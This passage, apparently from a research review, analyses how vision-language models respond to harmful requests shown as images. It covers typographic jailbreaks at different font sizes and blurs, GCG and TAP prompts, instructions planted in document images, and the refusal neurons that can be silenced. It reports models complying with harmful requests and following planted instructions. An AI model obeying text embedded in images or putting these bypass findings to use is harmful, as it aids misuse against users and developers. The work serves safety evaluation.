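On MM-SafetyBench, another of the study's test sets, the two good readers, InternVL and Qwen, gave full answers to 75% and 72% of requests, compared with 63% for LLaVA. But LLaVA also failed to follow 15% of the requests. Leaving those out raises its rate to 63 ÷ 85 = 74%, almost the same as the other two. The models' rates may therefore differ largely because some understood the task more often than others. This correction is approximate, because failing to follow a request isn't always a misreading.

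### What else differs between good and poor readers

These models differ in many ways besides reading skill. Other differences can confound the correlation because they affect both the reading score and the compliance rate, or because they happen to accompany good reading.

Safety training is probably the most important factor. In MMJailBench, compliance across typed and pictured requests combined ranged from 2% for GPT-5 to 78% for GLM-4.6V. Wang and colleagues note that models with comparable general abilities can differ greatly in vulnerability. Differences in reading skill can't explain a range this wide among models that misread few images. If a model reads 90% of requests and complies with 20% of all requests, reading the rest would raise its compliance rate to only about 22%, provided it treated the additional requests like the others.

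Models also differ in how readily they follow instructions in images. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested ten recent models on documents shown as images, each containing a planted instruction to use an unrelated tool. The models also answered questions about each document, a rough check of reading. The table gives both results as percentages.

| Model | Answered the questions correctly | Followed the planted instruction |
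|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 98.7 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.9 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 99.7 | 58.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.7 | 64.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.71, which neither confirms nor rules out a relationship. Among models with nearly perfect scores on the questions, some never followed planted instructions and others followed them most of the time. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI never followed them in this test, which suggests that developers' training choices matter more here than reading skill.

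Training after pretraining strongly affects how readily a model follows instructions. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compared four open-weight models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. On Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of planted instructions rose from 2% to 69% for typed text, but only from 0% to 5% for images. A model doesn't need visual recognition to read typed text, so better reading cannot explain the large rise.

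*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* tested misreading more directly by comparing how often models carried out planted instructions in original text, in page images and in transcripts of those images made with text-recognition software. Models carried out 71% of the instructions in the original text, 42% in the transcripts, which contained recognition errors, and 1% in the images. Correcting the errors in the relevant passage raised the transcript rate by 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. When the user permitted the action, Gemini carried out every instruction in the same images. The low rate for images therefore mostly reflects how the models treated the instructions, not an inability to read them.

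Release date and size also make the comparison harder. Newer models tend to follow instructions more reliably, which can raise compliance with harmful requests, as better reading can, but their additional safety training with images lowers it. Larger models often read better too, and a developer may give different sizes different safety training. The correlation between reading skill and compliance could therefore be positive in one set of models and negative in another, even if reading has the same effect in both.

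Statistical adjustment cannot solve this problem with a handful of models. A simple regression of success on reading skill, safety training, instruction-following, release date and size has six coefficients, including the intercept, but Kimura and colleagues had only five data points. More models would help only if these traits varied separately, for example if the set included good readers with little safety training and poor readers with a lot.

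### Why a correlation can disappear

A threshold in reading skill can make it correlate strongly with compliance among older models and hardly at all among newer ones. A model below the threshold can rarely comply because it understands so little of a request. Once models understand nearly every request, differences in compliance depend mostly on refusal and the quality of the answers.

The five invented models below illustrate this. Each has a fixed conditional compliance rate. The early versions differ greatly in the share of requests they read, while the later versions all read at least 95%.

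| Invented model | Conditional compliance rate | Early: requests read | Early: compliance rate | Later: requests read | Later: compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 95% | 47.5% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% | 96% | 28.8% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 8% | 97% | 38.8% |
| D | 30% | 80% | 24% | 98% | 29.4% |
| E | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 99% | 49.5% |

The correlation between how many requests a model reads and how often it complies is 0.95 for the early versions and 0.07 for the later ones, because the later models hardly differ in reading. Reading is equally necessary in both groups, and no model's safety training has changed.

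Kimura and colleagues compared models on both sides of such a threshold, so their result could be right for early 2024 but be weak evidence about the models of 2026. A weak correlation among recent models also wouldn't disprove the delivery hypothesis. The later versions of Models A, B and C comply far more often than the earlier ones because they can read more requests, and a comparison limited to the later versions would miss this increase.

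No study from 2026 appears to have correlated a reading benchmark with compliance across many models. Balakrishnan and colleagues examined the effect of legibility within each of four models rather than across models. MMJailBench comes closest to having the necessary data, since its judge labelled misreadings and harmful answers for 16 models, but the published analysis does not relate reading scores to compliance. With 16 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval that barely excludes zero. Several of the 16 come from the same developers, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent models would.

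## Experiments that alter the image or the model

Models differ in both reading skill and safety training, so comparing them cannot show which of the two affects compliance. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the model the same and changing only how legible the request is. They can also keep the request the same and switch off parts of the model to find out what its refusals depend on.

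### The same prompts at twelve sizes

Balakrishnan and colleagues printed 1,000 harmful prompts in black on a white square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They sent each image to four models with a neutral typed instruction, and also sent every prompt as typed text alone. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 through Microsoft's Azure service with its guardrails turned off, and ran Qwen3-VL-4B themselves, so hosted filters are unlikely to explain the results. The table gives compliance rates in per cent.

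| Model | 6 px | 8 px | 10 px | Average, 10 to 28 px | Highest at any size | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 18.2 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0 | 67.9 | 73.5 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

Compliance rises steeply as font size increases to about 10 pixels, then levels off. Between 10 and 28 pixels, no model's rate varies by more than 7 points. Some of that variation is chance. The study gives two rates for Qwen at 20 pixels, 48.2% in the font-size test and 43.4% in a test of image quality. Each model's highest rate therefore slightly overstates its typical rate for readable images. The gap between Qwen's rates for images and typed text is more likely about 4 points than near zero.

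This pattern follows from the earlier formula, compliance rate = R × (1 − F) × Q. Enlarging tiny print raises R, the share of requests read correctly. Once R is close to 1, larger print adds almost nothing, and the compliance rate depends on refusals (F) and the usefulness of the answers (Q). Legibility cannot explain why Mistral complied with readable images about eleven times as often as GPT-4o.

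If F and Q stayed the same at every size, dividing the 6-pixel rate by the average for readable sizes would estimate how much of the tiny print each model could read. The result is about 5% for GPT-4o, 7% for Claude, 20% for Mistral and 53% for Qwen. These estimates are rough because the judge, GPT-4o, counted any potentially useful information as compliance, so a model that recognised only the topic and gave a general answer could count as complying.

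The study did not ask the models to transcribe the images, but a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), examined why 50 prompts printed at 6 pixels had failed on GPT-4o. In 35 cases the model reported that it could not read the text, and in 10 it refused. When the researchers altered the images so that GPT-4o could read more of them, the unreadable cases fell to 10 and refusals rose to 28. Only one prompt got a harmful answer. The researchers had chosen prompts that GPT-4o answered when typed, so the refusals do not simply mean that these requests were unusually easy to recognise as harmful.

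Neither hypothesis about reading fits all of these results. The delivery hypothesis correctly predicts that models rarely comply with requests they cannot read. It also predicts that refusal training will miss harmful words in readable images, but all four models complied less with readable images than with typed text. The equivalence hypothesis predicts similar compliance rates for readable images and typed text. This is roughly true of Qwen, but the rate for readable images was 11 points lower for Mistral, 28 points lower for Claude and 29 points lower for GPT-4o.

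Changing the font size also differs from changing a model's reading skill. If a model's reading improved, it would probably comply with requests in smaller print, but the levelling-off gives no reason to expect it to comply more often with requests in print it could already read.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used a lenient judge that counted partial help and still found no advantage for images, which makes it less likely that strict scoring explains MMJailBench's lower rates for images. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL all had successors by December 2026, so the rates are dated.

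### Blur, rotation and contrast

In a second test, Balakrishnan and colleagues kept the text at 20 pixels and degraded the image in nine ways. Noise, a grey background, inverted colours and lower contrast made little difference. The table shows compliance rates in per cent for the unaltered image and some of the stronger changes.

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
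|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0 | 3.2 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Heavy blur nearly eliminated compliance on Claude and cut it by about two-thirds on Mistral. Rotation roughly halved compliance on Claude, Mistral and Qwen. Claude's rate fell from 18% to 8% or 9%, although the study describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, but it started so low that a fall would have been hard to detect.

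Lower compliance does not always mean that the model failed to read the text. For images rotated by 90°, Balakrishnan and Mendapara classed 28 of GPT-4o's 50 failures as refusals and only 12 as unreadable. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* that mild image changes can weaken refusal before they harm understanding. F can therefore change along with legibility, which is another reason to treat the reading estimates above as rough.

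### A distance that tracks legibility

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict compliance from the image alone. They used embedding models, which convert text or pictures into vectors so that items with similar content lie close together. For each prompt they compared the vector of the typed text with the vector of its image, after scaling both to a length of 1. The distance d between two such vectors depends only on the angle θ between them:

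d² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. With the embedding model JinaCLIP, images resembled their own text more closely as the print grew. The average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, equivalent to a rise in the cosine from 0.20 to 0.41.

Compliance rose as this distance fell. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 with a second embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Each correlation compares font sizes within one target model, so it cannot explain why some models comply more than others. An image has the same distance whichever model receives it, yet at a font size of 20 pixels compliance ranged from 7.7% on GPT-4o to 73.8% on Mistral.

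Even within a model, the correlation depends heavily on the two smallest sizes. For the ten sizes from 10 pixels up, the published figures give a JinaCLIP correlation of +0.21 for GPT-4o, +0.80 for Claude, −0.13 for Mistral and −0.57 for Qwen. Once the text is readable, the distance has no consistent relationship with compliance, so it seems mainly to measure legibility.

### Prompts built to work as text

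The large advantage of typed text on GPT-4o and Claude partly reflects how the prompts were made. They came from a collection in *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) built to test text-only models. Its developers started with harmful questions that models did not commonly refuse, used several attack methods to rework them into about 240,000 candidates, and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the largest share of models. This process selected prompts that work as typed text, with no similar selection for prompts that work as images, so it inflates the typed baseline.

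The prompts are of four types. GCG prompts contain strings of characters, often meaningless to people, tuned by a computer search to make a model more likely to answer. GPTFuzz automatically varies existing jailbreak prompts, and TAP uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly. The fourth type consists of jailbreak prompts written mainly by people. Each cell of the table gives the compliance rate in per cent, first for typed prompts and then for prompts shown as images at 20 pixels.

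| Type of prompt | Number | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 229 | 76 → 5 | 59 → 11 | 96 → 75 | 72 → 73 |
| GPTFuzz | 62 | 50 → 0 | 24 → 13 | 68 → 58 | 34 → 39 |
| TAP | 125 | 71 → 38 | 51 → 19 | 84 → 80 | 58 → 57 |
| Other jailbreak prompts | 582 | 10 → 2 | 43 → 21 | 83 → 74 | 39 → 38 |

GCG prompts should lose the most effectiveness when shown as images, because GCG tunes a sequence of text tokens and an image replaces those tokens with visual ones. They did lose the most on GPT-4o and Claude. Leaving them out shrinks the advantage of typed text from 28 to 15 points on GPT-4o, from 28 to 23 on Claude and from 11 to 8 on Mistral. GCG prompts therefore account for nearly half of the advantage on GPT-4o, but only about a fifth on Claude and a quarter on Mistral.

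This explanation fits Qwen less well, since GCG prompts worked as well on it in images as in text. Qwen might have answered the underlying questions even without the tuned strings, because the collection started with questions that models did not commonly refuse. The study did not test the questions without the strings, so this cannot be checked.

Embedding distance alone does not explain the differences in compliance between prompt types. GPTFuzz and GCG images were closest to their typed versions, with average distances of 1.07 and 1.09, but GPT-4o complied with almost none of them. It complied with 38% of TAP images, whose average distance was 1.12.

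Some of the remaining advantage of typed text may come from the lack of an attached image. Zhang and colleagues found that a line drawing unrelated to the request made some models more cautious, as a blank image had. The drawing raised refusal of borderline but harmless requests from 10% to 58% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 13% to 44% on GPT-4o mini. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested close relatives of these two models, but not the models themselves.

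The typed instruction that accompanies an image could also affect refusal, even when its wording is neutral. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of borderline requests with no image and no system message, the standing instruction a developer gives a model. A system message asking it to respond to the text of the request raised this to 24%, and adding a mention of any attached file raised it to 40%, although no file was attached.

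### Early maps of harmful and harmless requests

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether words in an image trigger refusal in the same way as typed words. With open-weight models, they can also examine activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a request.

In an early experiment, Gong and colleagues compared how the models in the FigStep study represented harmful and harmless questions. They covered three topics (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) and had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions on each. They presented every question as plain typed text, as typed text with FigStep's wording, and as a FigStep image. They then took a vector from the model's last layer for each version and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which draws a flat map while trying to keep close neighbours together.

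The overlap between harmful and harmless questions described earlier for MiniGPT-4 appeared only with the images. The two groups stayed separate even when the same FigStep wording was typed as text, so wording alone does not explain the overlap. Gong and colleagues reported similar patterns for LLaVA and CogVLM.

The maps fit the researchers' view that safety training had not extended to images, but they do not establish it. Gong and colleagues gave no numerical measure of the overlap and did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

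D'Incà and colleagues found a difference between harmful and harmless inputs that was hard to detect. They calculated a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation for typed prompts it accepted from its average for typed prompts it refused. They then compared this direction with activations for harmful and harmless pictures in Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B. In all three models, the direction barely distinguished harmful pictures from harmless ones. In Gemma 3, the activations for both pointed strongly towards refusal.

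The pictures shared a large visual component that obscured the difference between harmful and harmless ones. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this component by averaging activations for plain, randomly coloured images, then subtracted it. This moved the activations for harmful pictures towards refusal and those for harmless pictures towards acceptance, so a direction learned entirely from typed text also carried information about whether a picture was harmful. Overlapping activations can therefore still contain a usable safety signal. This does not overturn FigStep's result, because the models were newer, the measure of separation was different and the pictures did not show written requests.

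*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports the opposite shift, in which adding an image makes unsafe requests look safe to the model. Both accounts could be right, but for different models. In the blank-image tests, adding the image made some models more cautious and others much more compliant.

### How text from an image enters the language model

Maps of activations show only what accompanies a behaviour. To find causes, researchers can alter the activations while the model runs. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, used this method to study reading in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared activations for photographs containing text with activations for copies with the text painted over, then removed the main directions in which the two sets differed.

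Removing the text signal from Qwen3-VL-4B cut accuracy on questions about the text by up to 70 points, with the largest drop about halfway through the layers. A similar intervention slightly improved object counting, so it did not simply disable vision. In InternVL3.5-4B, the effect peaked near the input, and removing the text signal also damaged counting and spatial reasoning. Reading is therefore fairly separate from other visual processing in some models and less so in others.

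*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in its input. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the heads that matter for transcribing text in images overlap with general-purpose heads for retrieving and copying information. If models process words from images with the same components as other text, those words could plausibly reach the same refusal mechanism. Neither this study nor the preceding one tested refusal.

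### Finding the neurons behind refusal

Li and colleagues searched for that mechanism in ten open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that cause a model to refuse harmful typed requests, then ran a similar search with harmful pictures. In their study, a neuron is a single number computed at a particular place in a layer.

For the text search, the researchers collected 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests. They kept the harmful requests a model refused and the harmless ones it answered, so that the labels reflected the model's behaviour as well as the topic. A simple classifier then identified the neurons whose activity differed most between the two groups, which narrowed roughly a million candidates to about 2,000 per model.

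A neuron can be active during refusal without causing it, so the researchers tested up to 500 of the highest-ranked candidate neurons individually. They set each neuron to its average value for harmless requests, ran the model on 250 harmful ones, and measured how much this reduced the probability that the answer would start with a refusal. A neuron passed if its effect was clearly larger than that of 300 control neurons, after a correction for the number of tests.

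Li and colleagues ran the search three times because other neurons may take over when one is silenced. In each new round, they kept the neurons confirmed in earlier rounds fixed at their average values on harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

The search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points on new requests from the same datasets and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different dataset. General ability hardly changed, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, moving by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with complete results.

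For the picture search, Li and colleagues paired 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images with the same neutral typed instruction. They searched one more type of component than in the text search but found only 0 to 9 neurons per model. The table compares the two sets of neurons and gives changes in refusal in percentage points.

| Measure | Neurons found with typed text | Neurons found with pictures |
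|---|---|---|
| Number per model | 48 to 130 | 0 to 9 |
| Change on new material from the same sources | −9 to −33 | −3 to −40 |
| Change for typed harmful requests, averaged over eight image conditions | −8 to −87 | −1 to +6 |
| Change for a neutral instruction with a harmful scene | 0 to −33 | −7 to +24 |

The picture neurons had sizeable effects on images from the same sources but no consistent effect elsewhere. They may respond to features specific to the image set, since more than four-fifths of its harmful pictures came from one dataset. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful scenes by 20 points on average, even though the typed instruction was neutral. Refusal of scenes therefore seems to depend partly on neurons that also matter for typed requests.

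These neurons do not control refusal equally in every model. On Qwen3.5-9B, silencing them reduced standard refusal phrases by 30.5 points on requests from the different dataset, but a judge that read the whole answers found that refusal fell by only 7.5 points, so the model often still declined without using those phrases. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the two falls were almost the same, at 22.5 and 21 points. The search may favour neurons that affect phrasing, because it measured the probability of refusal words at the start of an answer.

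Li and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that refusal of typed text is concentrated in about five directions in activation space, while refusal of pictures is spread over at least 50. On Qwen2.5-VL, removing five picture-related directions reduced refusal phrases by 33 points, and removing 50 reduced them by 53. But removing random directions also reduced refusal, by 11 and 25 points.

After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, the reduction is 25 points for one picture-related direction, 22 for five and 28 for 50, so the specific effect barely grows as more directions are removed. Only this model had a random comparison. The failure to find a small set of picture neurons is better supported, although the search might have missed mechanisms that depend on several neurons acting together or that lie in the image encoder.

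### Do words in an image reach the same neurons?

The picture search used scenes rather than written requests, so it is not direct evidence about text in images. For that question, Li and colleagues rely mainly on the models' answers. Given the same neutral instruction, the ten models refused 65% of the time on average when the image showed a harmful scene and 88% when it showed a written harmful request. The researchers infer that reading the words reactivates the refusal mechanism for typed text.

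Another of their comparisons supports the first part of this inference, that words in an image can trigger refusal. The models received harmless typed questions, either alone or with an unrelated image. On average they refused 3% of the questions when there was no image, 14% with a harmless photograph and 29% with an image of a harmful request.

Neither comparison shows that the words act through the same neurons. A model might refuse written requests more often than scenes because they are usually more explicit, whatever the mechanism. FigStep's maps also suggest that the connection between reading and refusal was weaker in at least some older models.

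The neuron experiments come close to a direct test, but Li and colleagues give no separate result for silencing the text neurons when the harmful words appear only in the image. Silencing these neurons lowered refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 points on average across eight image conditions, three of which showed the request in words. Because the typed message also contained the harmful request in every condition, the typed words could account for the whole effect.

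The choice of requests also limits what the results can show. Li and colleagues kept 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused when they were typed. The results therefore concern requests that refusal training already covers well, and the link between reading skill and refusal may be weaker for subtler requests.

A direct test would show a harmful request only as an image, with a neutral typed instruction, and measure how often the model refuses before and after silencing the text neurons. If refusals fell much more than they did after silencing the same number of random neurons, that would be strong evidence that typed and pictured words share a refusal mechanism. If refusals stayed high, the model would have to be recognising harmful words in images in some other way.

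## Size and successive releases in open-weight model families

Comparing models within one developer's family removes some of the differences that confuse comparisons between developers. Models of different sizes in the same release usually share training data and methods, and successive releases often share a design. These comparisons are still imperfect, because developers may train small models differently from large ones and change many things at once in a new release. The most useful figures come from Li and colleagues, who used their benchmark, VISAFE-EVAL, to measure how often ten open-weight models refuse the same harmful requests when typed and when shown as images.

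### How VISAFE-EVAL works

Li and colleagues started with 1,873 harmful requests from the test sets MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench. A quality check left 992, and they kept the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused when the request was typed. They tested each request under eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful scene, and the request itself in plain print, in handwriting or as a poster. The typed message was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question or a fixed neutral instruction about the image. GPT-4o labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance.

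Three of these combinations form the three-arm test described earlier: the harmful request typed alone, the same typed request with a blank image, and the request printed in an image with the neutral instruction. The table gives refusal rates in per cent. The last two columns show the image rate minus each typed rate, so a negative number means the model refused the image version less often.

| Model | Typed | Typed, blank image | Image of text | Image minus typed | Image minus typed with blank |
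|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.8 | −11.9 | −6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 | −13.3 | −23.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.1 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 | −3.1 | −2.0 |
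| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.1 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 | −17.5 | −10.1 |

Small differences in the table could be chance. If two rates are both close to p and each comes from n requests, the 95% margin on their difference is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With 472 requests, the margin of error for a difference between two rates is about 3 points when the rates are near 95% and 5 points when they are near 85%. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller because the same requests appear in every condition, but a two-point difference is still weak evidence of a real one.

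The typed and image versions also differ in wording. Li and colleagues wrote the neutral instruction for pictures of activities, so it suits a printed sentence less well. Some refusals may be accidental, because the judge had only two labels and was instructed to count a generic non-answer as a refusal. A model that misread the image and replied vaguely could therefore appear to have refused. The rates also don't measure how much help the other answers gave.

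The researchers kept only requests that at most two of the ten models complied with when typed, so the average refusal rate for typed requests could not fall below 80%. This filter raises the typed refusal rate most for models that comply often, and the researchers applied no similar filter to the image versions. The selection may therefore explain some of the drop in refusals from typed text to images among the weaker models.

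### Model size

The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model refuses harmful requests 13 percentage points less often when they are shown as images than when they are typed. This gap narrows to 2 points at 8 billion parameters and almost nothing at 32 billion, but only the first drop is larger than chance could easily produce. From the 2B to the 8B version, refusal rose by 11 points for typed requests and 23 points for images.

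Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since two refusal rates close to 100% cannot be far apart. The 2B version failed to refuse 14.4% of typed requests and 27.7% of images, a ratio of 1.9. For the 8B version, the figures were 3.0% and 4.9%, a ratio of 1.6. The larger model let through far fewer requests in either form, but much of the relative gap between images and text remained. The second ratio is imprecise because only about 14 typed requests and 23 images got through.

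The blank-image condition makes the effect of size clearer. Attaching a blank image to typed requests raised the 2B version's refusal rate from 86% to 96%. Compared with typed requests accompanied by a blank image, putting the words in the image lowered refusal by 23 points in the 2B version, 3 points in the 8B version and not at all in the 32B version. Using this baseline also reduces the selection problem, which arises because the researchers chose requests by how models answered them without an image.

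InternVL3.5 shows no such trend. The shortfall was 3 points for the 8B model and 4 points for the 14B model, and the 14B model refused slightly less often in both forms. However, the 14B model is less than twice the size of the 8B model, and the study included no small InternVL model. Qwen3-VL also changed little above 8 billion parameters, so the results for both families are consistent with size mattering only among the smallest models.

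Better reading is unlikely to explain the improvement in Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists OCRBench scores of 858, 896 and 895 out of 1,000 for the standard versions with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the 2B version reads only a little worse than the others. The harmful text in VISAFE-EVAL also clearly affected the 2B version's responses. When the typed message was an unrelated harmless question, it refused 15% of the time with a blank image and 60% with an image of a harmful request. It recognised enough of the words to respond to them, but it responded inconsistently.

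The delivery hypothesis predicts that larger models will have a wider gap if they read better. In Qwen3-VL the gap instead narrows with size, which fits the equivalence hypothesis better. It also fits a simpler explanation, that small models refuse harmful requests less reliably in general, and especially when the input is unfamiliar. The largest versions were also the least misled in SCAM's test of misleading labels, although those labels were not harmful requests.

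### Successive Qwen releases

Refusal rates rose across three successive Qwen releases of similar size. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B to Qwen3.5-9B, refusal of typed requests rose from 91% to 97% to nearly 100%, and refusal of requests shown as images rose from 79% to 95% to 100%. Both increases exceed the sampling margin. In MMJailBench, compliance also fell, from about 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 20% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

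Qwen2.5-VL refuses harmful requests shown as images less often than typed ones. The gap is 12 points, but it shrinks to 6 when the typed requests are accompanied by a blank image. Attaching an image does not generally lower refusal, since the model refused 91% of typed requests both with a harmless photograph and with no image. For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference between typed and image requests is no greater than chance when the typed requests include a blank image.

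A model could also reach 100% by refusing whenever it sees alarming words. The harmless questions shown with harmful text check for this. The table compares refusal rates, in per cent, for these questions and for the harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless question, blank image | Harmless question, harmful text in image | Neutral instruction, harmful text in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.9 | 32.1 | 78.8 |
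| Qwen3-VL-2B | 15.3 | 59.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.3 | 42.9 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9 | 54.5 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.1 | 10.6 | 100.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B refused more of the harmful requests than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, but it also refused more of the harmless questions, so some of its progress may come from greater caution about harmful words in general. Qwen3.5-9B improved on both measures, refusing every harmful request in an image and answering about nine in ten harmless questions when the same words were present. The 2B model hardly distinguished between the harmful requests and the harmless questions. The 32B version of Qwen3-VL was no better than the 8B version at answering the harmless questions.

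Li and colleagues class Qwen3.5 as natively multimodal and the two earlier models as adapted. Qwen3.5's improvement over its predecessor could therefore come from training on images from the start, more safety data or both.

The perfect score, with no successes in 472 attempts, puts the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at about 3/472, or 0.6%, but only for plain requests like those in the test. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another team's assessment that Qwen3-VL does well on fixed safety benchmarks but may remain vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks. That assessment is consistent with a high refusal rate for plain sentences in black print. By December 2026, newer open-weight models had overtaken all ten models in the benchmark.

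### Reasoning variants and other exceptions

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with and without having it write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning version refused typed requests almost as often as the standard one (98.5% compared with 99.6%). When the requests were images of text, it refused 93.9%, while the standard version refused all of them. The difference is about 29 requests, which is too many to attribute to chance.

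The difference was much larger for harmful scenes with the same neutral instruction, where refusal fell from 93% to 51%. The reasoning version's refusal rate thus fell most where the harm was least explicit. This may be because a neutral instruction leaves the user's purpose open, and a model that considers several interpretations may settle on a harmless one. The study did not analyze the written reasoning to test this idea.

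A limit on answer length may also be a cause. Li and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens in their search for refusal neurons. If the same limit applied here, some responses would have been cut off during the reasoning, before the model reached an answer, and it is unclear how the judge would have labelled them. Lower sensitivity to harmful words seems an unlikely cause, because both versions refused 11% of harmless questions shown with harmful text.

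GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a reasoning model from another developer, had the lowest refusal rates, at 79% of typed requests and 62% of those shown as images. About 7 points of the 17.5-point gap already appeared with a blank image. The study did not test a version of it without reasoning, so the low rates may have nothing to do with reasoning. The Qwen pair is the only direct comparison, which is too little to show that reasoning generally makes models easier to exploit through images.

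Gemma 4 31B is the clearest exception in the other direction, refusing 99.5% of requests shown as images and 94.5% of typed requests. It also refused 98.2% of typed requests accompanied by a blank image and 99.5% of those with a harmless photograph. Almost any image makes this model more cautious, so its higher refusal rate for requests shown as images is weak evidence that it recognises harmful words better in an image than in typed text.

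### Compliance with short phrases in images

VISAFE-EVAL measures refusal and includes only one or two sizes of most models. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often answers are unsafe, which is closer to the compliance rate used elsewhere. It tested 11 open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 100,440 pairs of images and typed questions in ten languages. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with human labels 93% of the time in a sample of 3,840.

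In about half of the pairs, the typed question is harmful and the image is harmless. In the other half, the typed question is mild and the harmful content is in the image, as a picture, a printed phrase or both. The phrases are usually a few words long. This half resembles MM-SafetyBench more than VISAFE-EVAL, because the model has to combine the question with the image to understand what the user wants. The judge did not label misreadings separately.

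The table gives compliance rates in per cent for three Qwen releases. Each figure is an average over the sizes in brackets.

| Qwen release | Harmful typed question | Printed phrase | Picture | Picture and printed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2B, 7B) | 69.8 | 43.6 | 21.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B) | 55.2 | 42.4 | 22.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B, 8B) | 33.3 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 35.6 |

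The averages cover different sets of model sizes, but the mean sizes are similar (4.5, 5.0 and 4.7 billion parameters), so size is unlikely to explain the falls. Each column uses the same material for all three releases, so its rates can be compared from one release to the next. The typed questions and the images cover different subjects, so comparing their rates within one release would be misleading.

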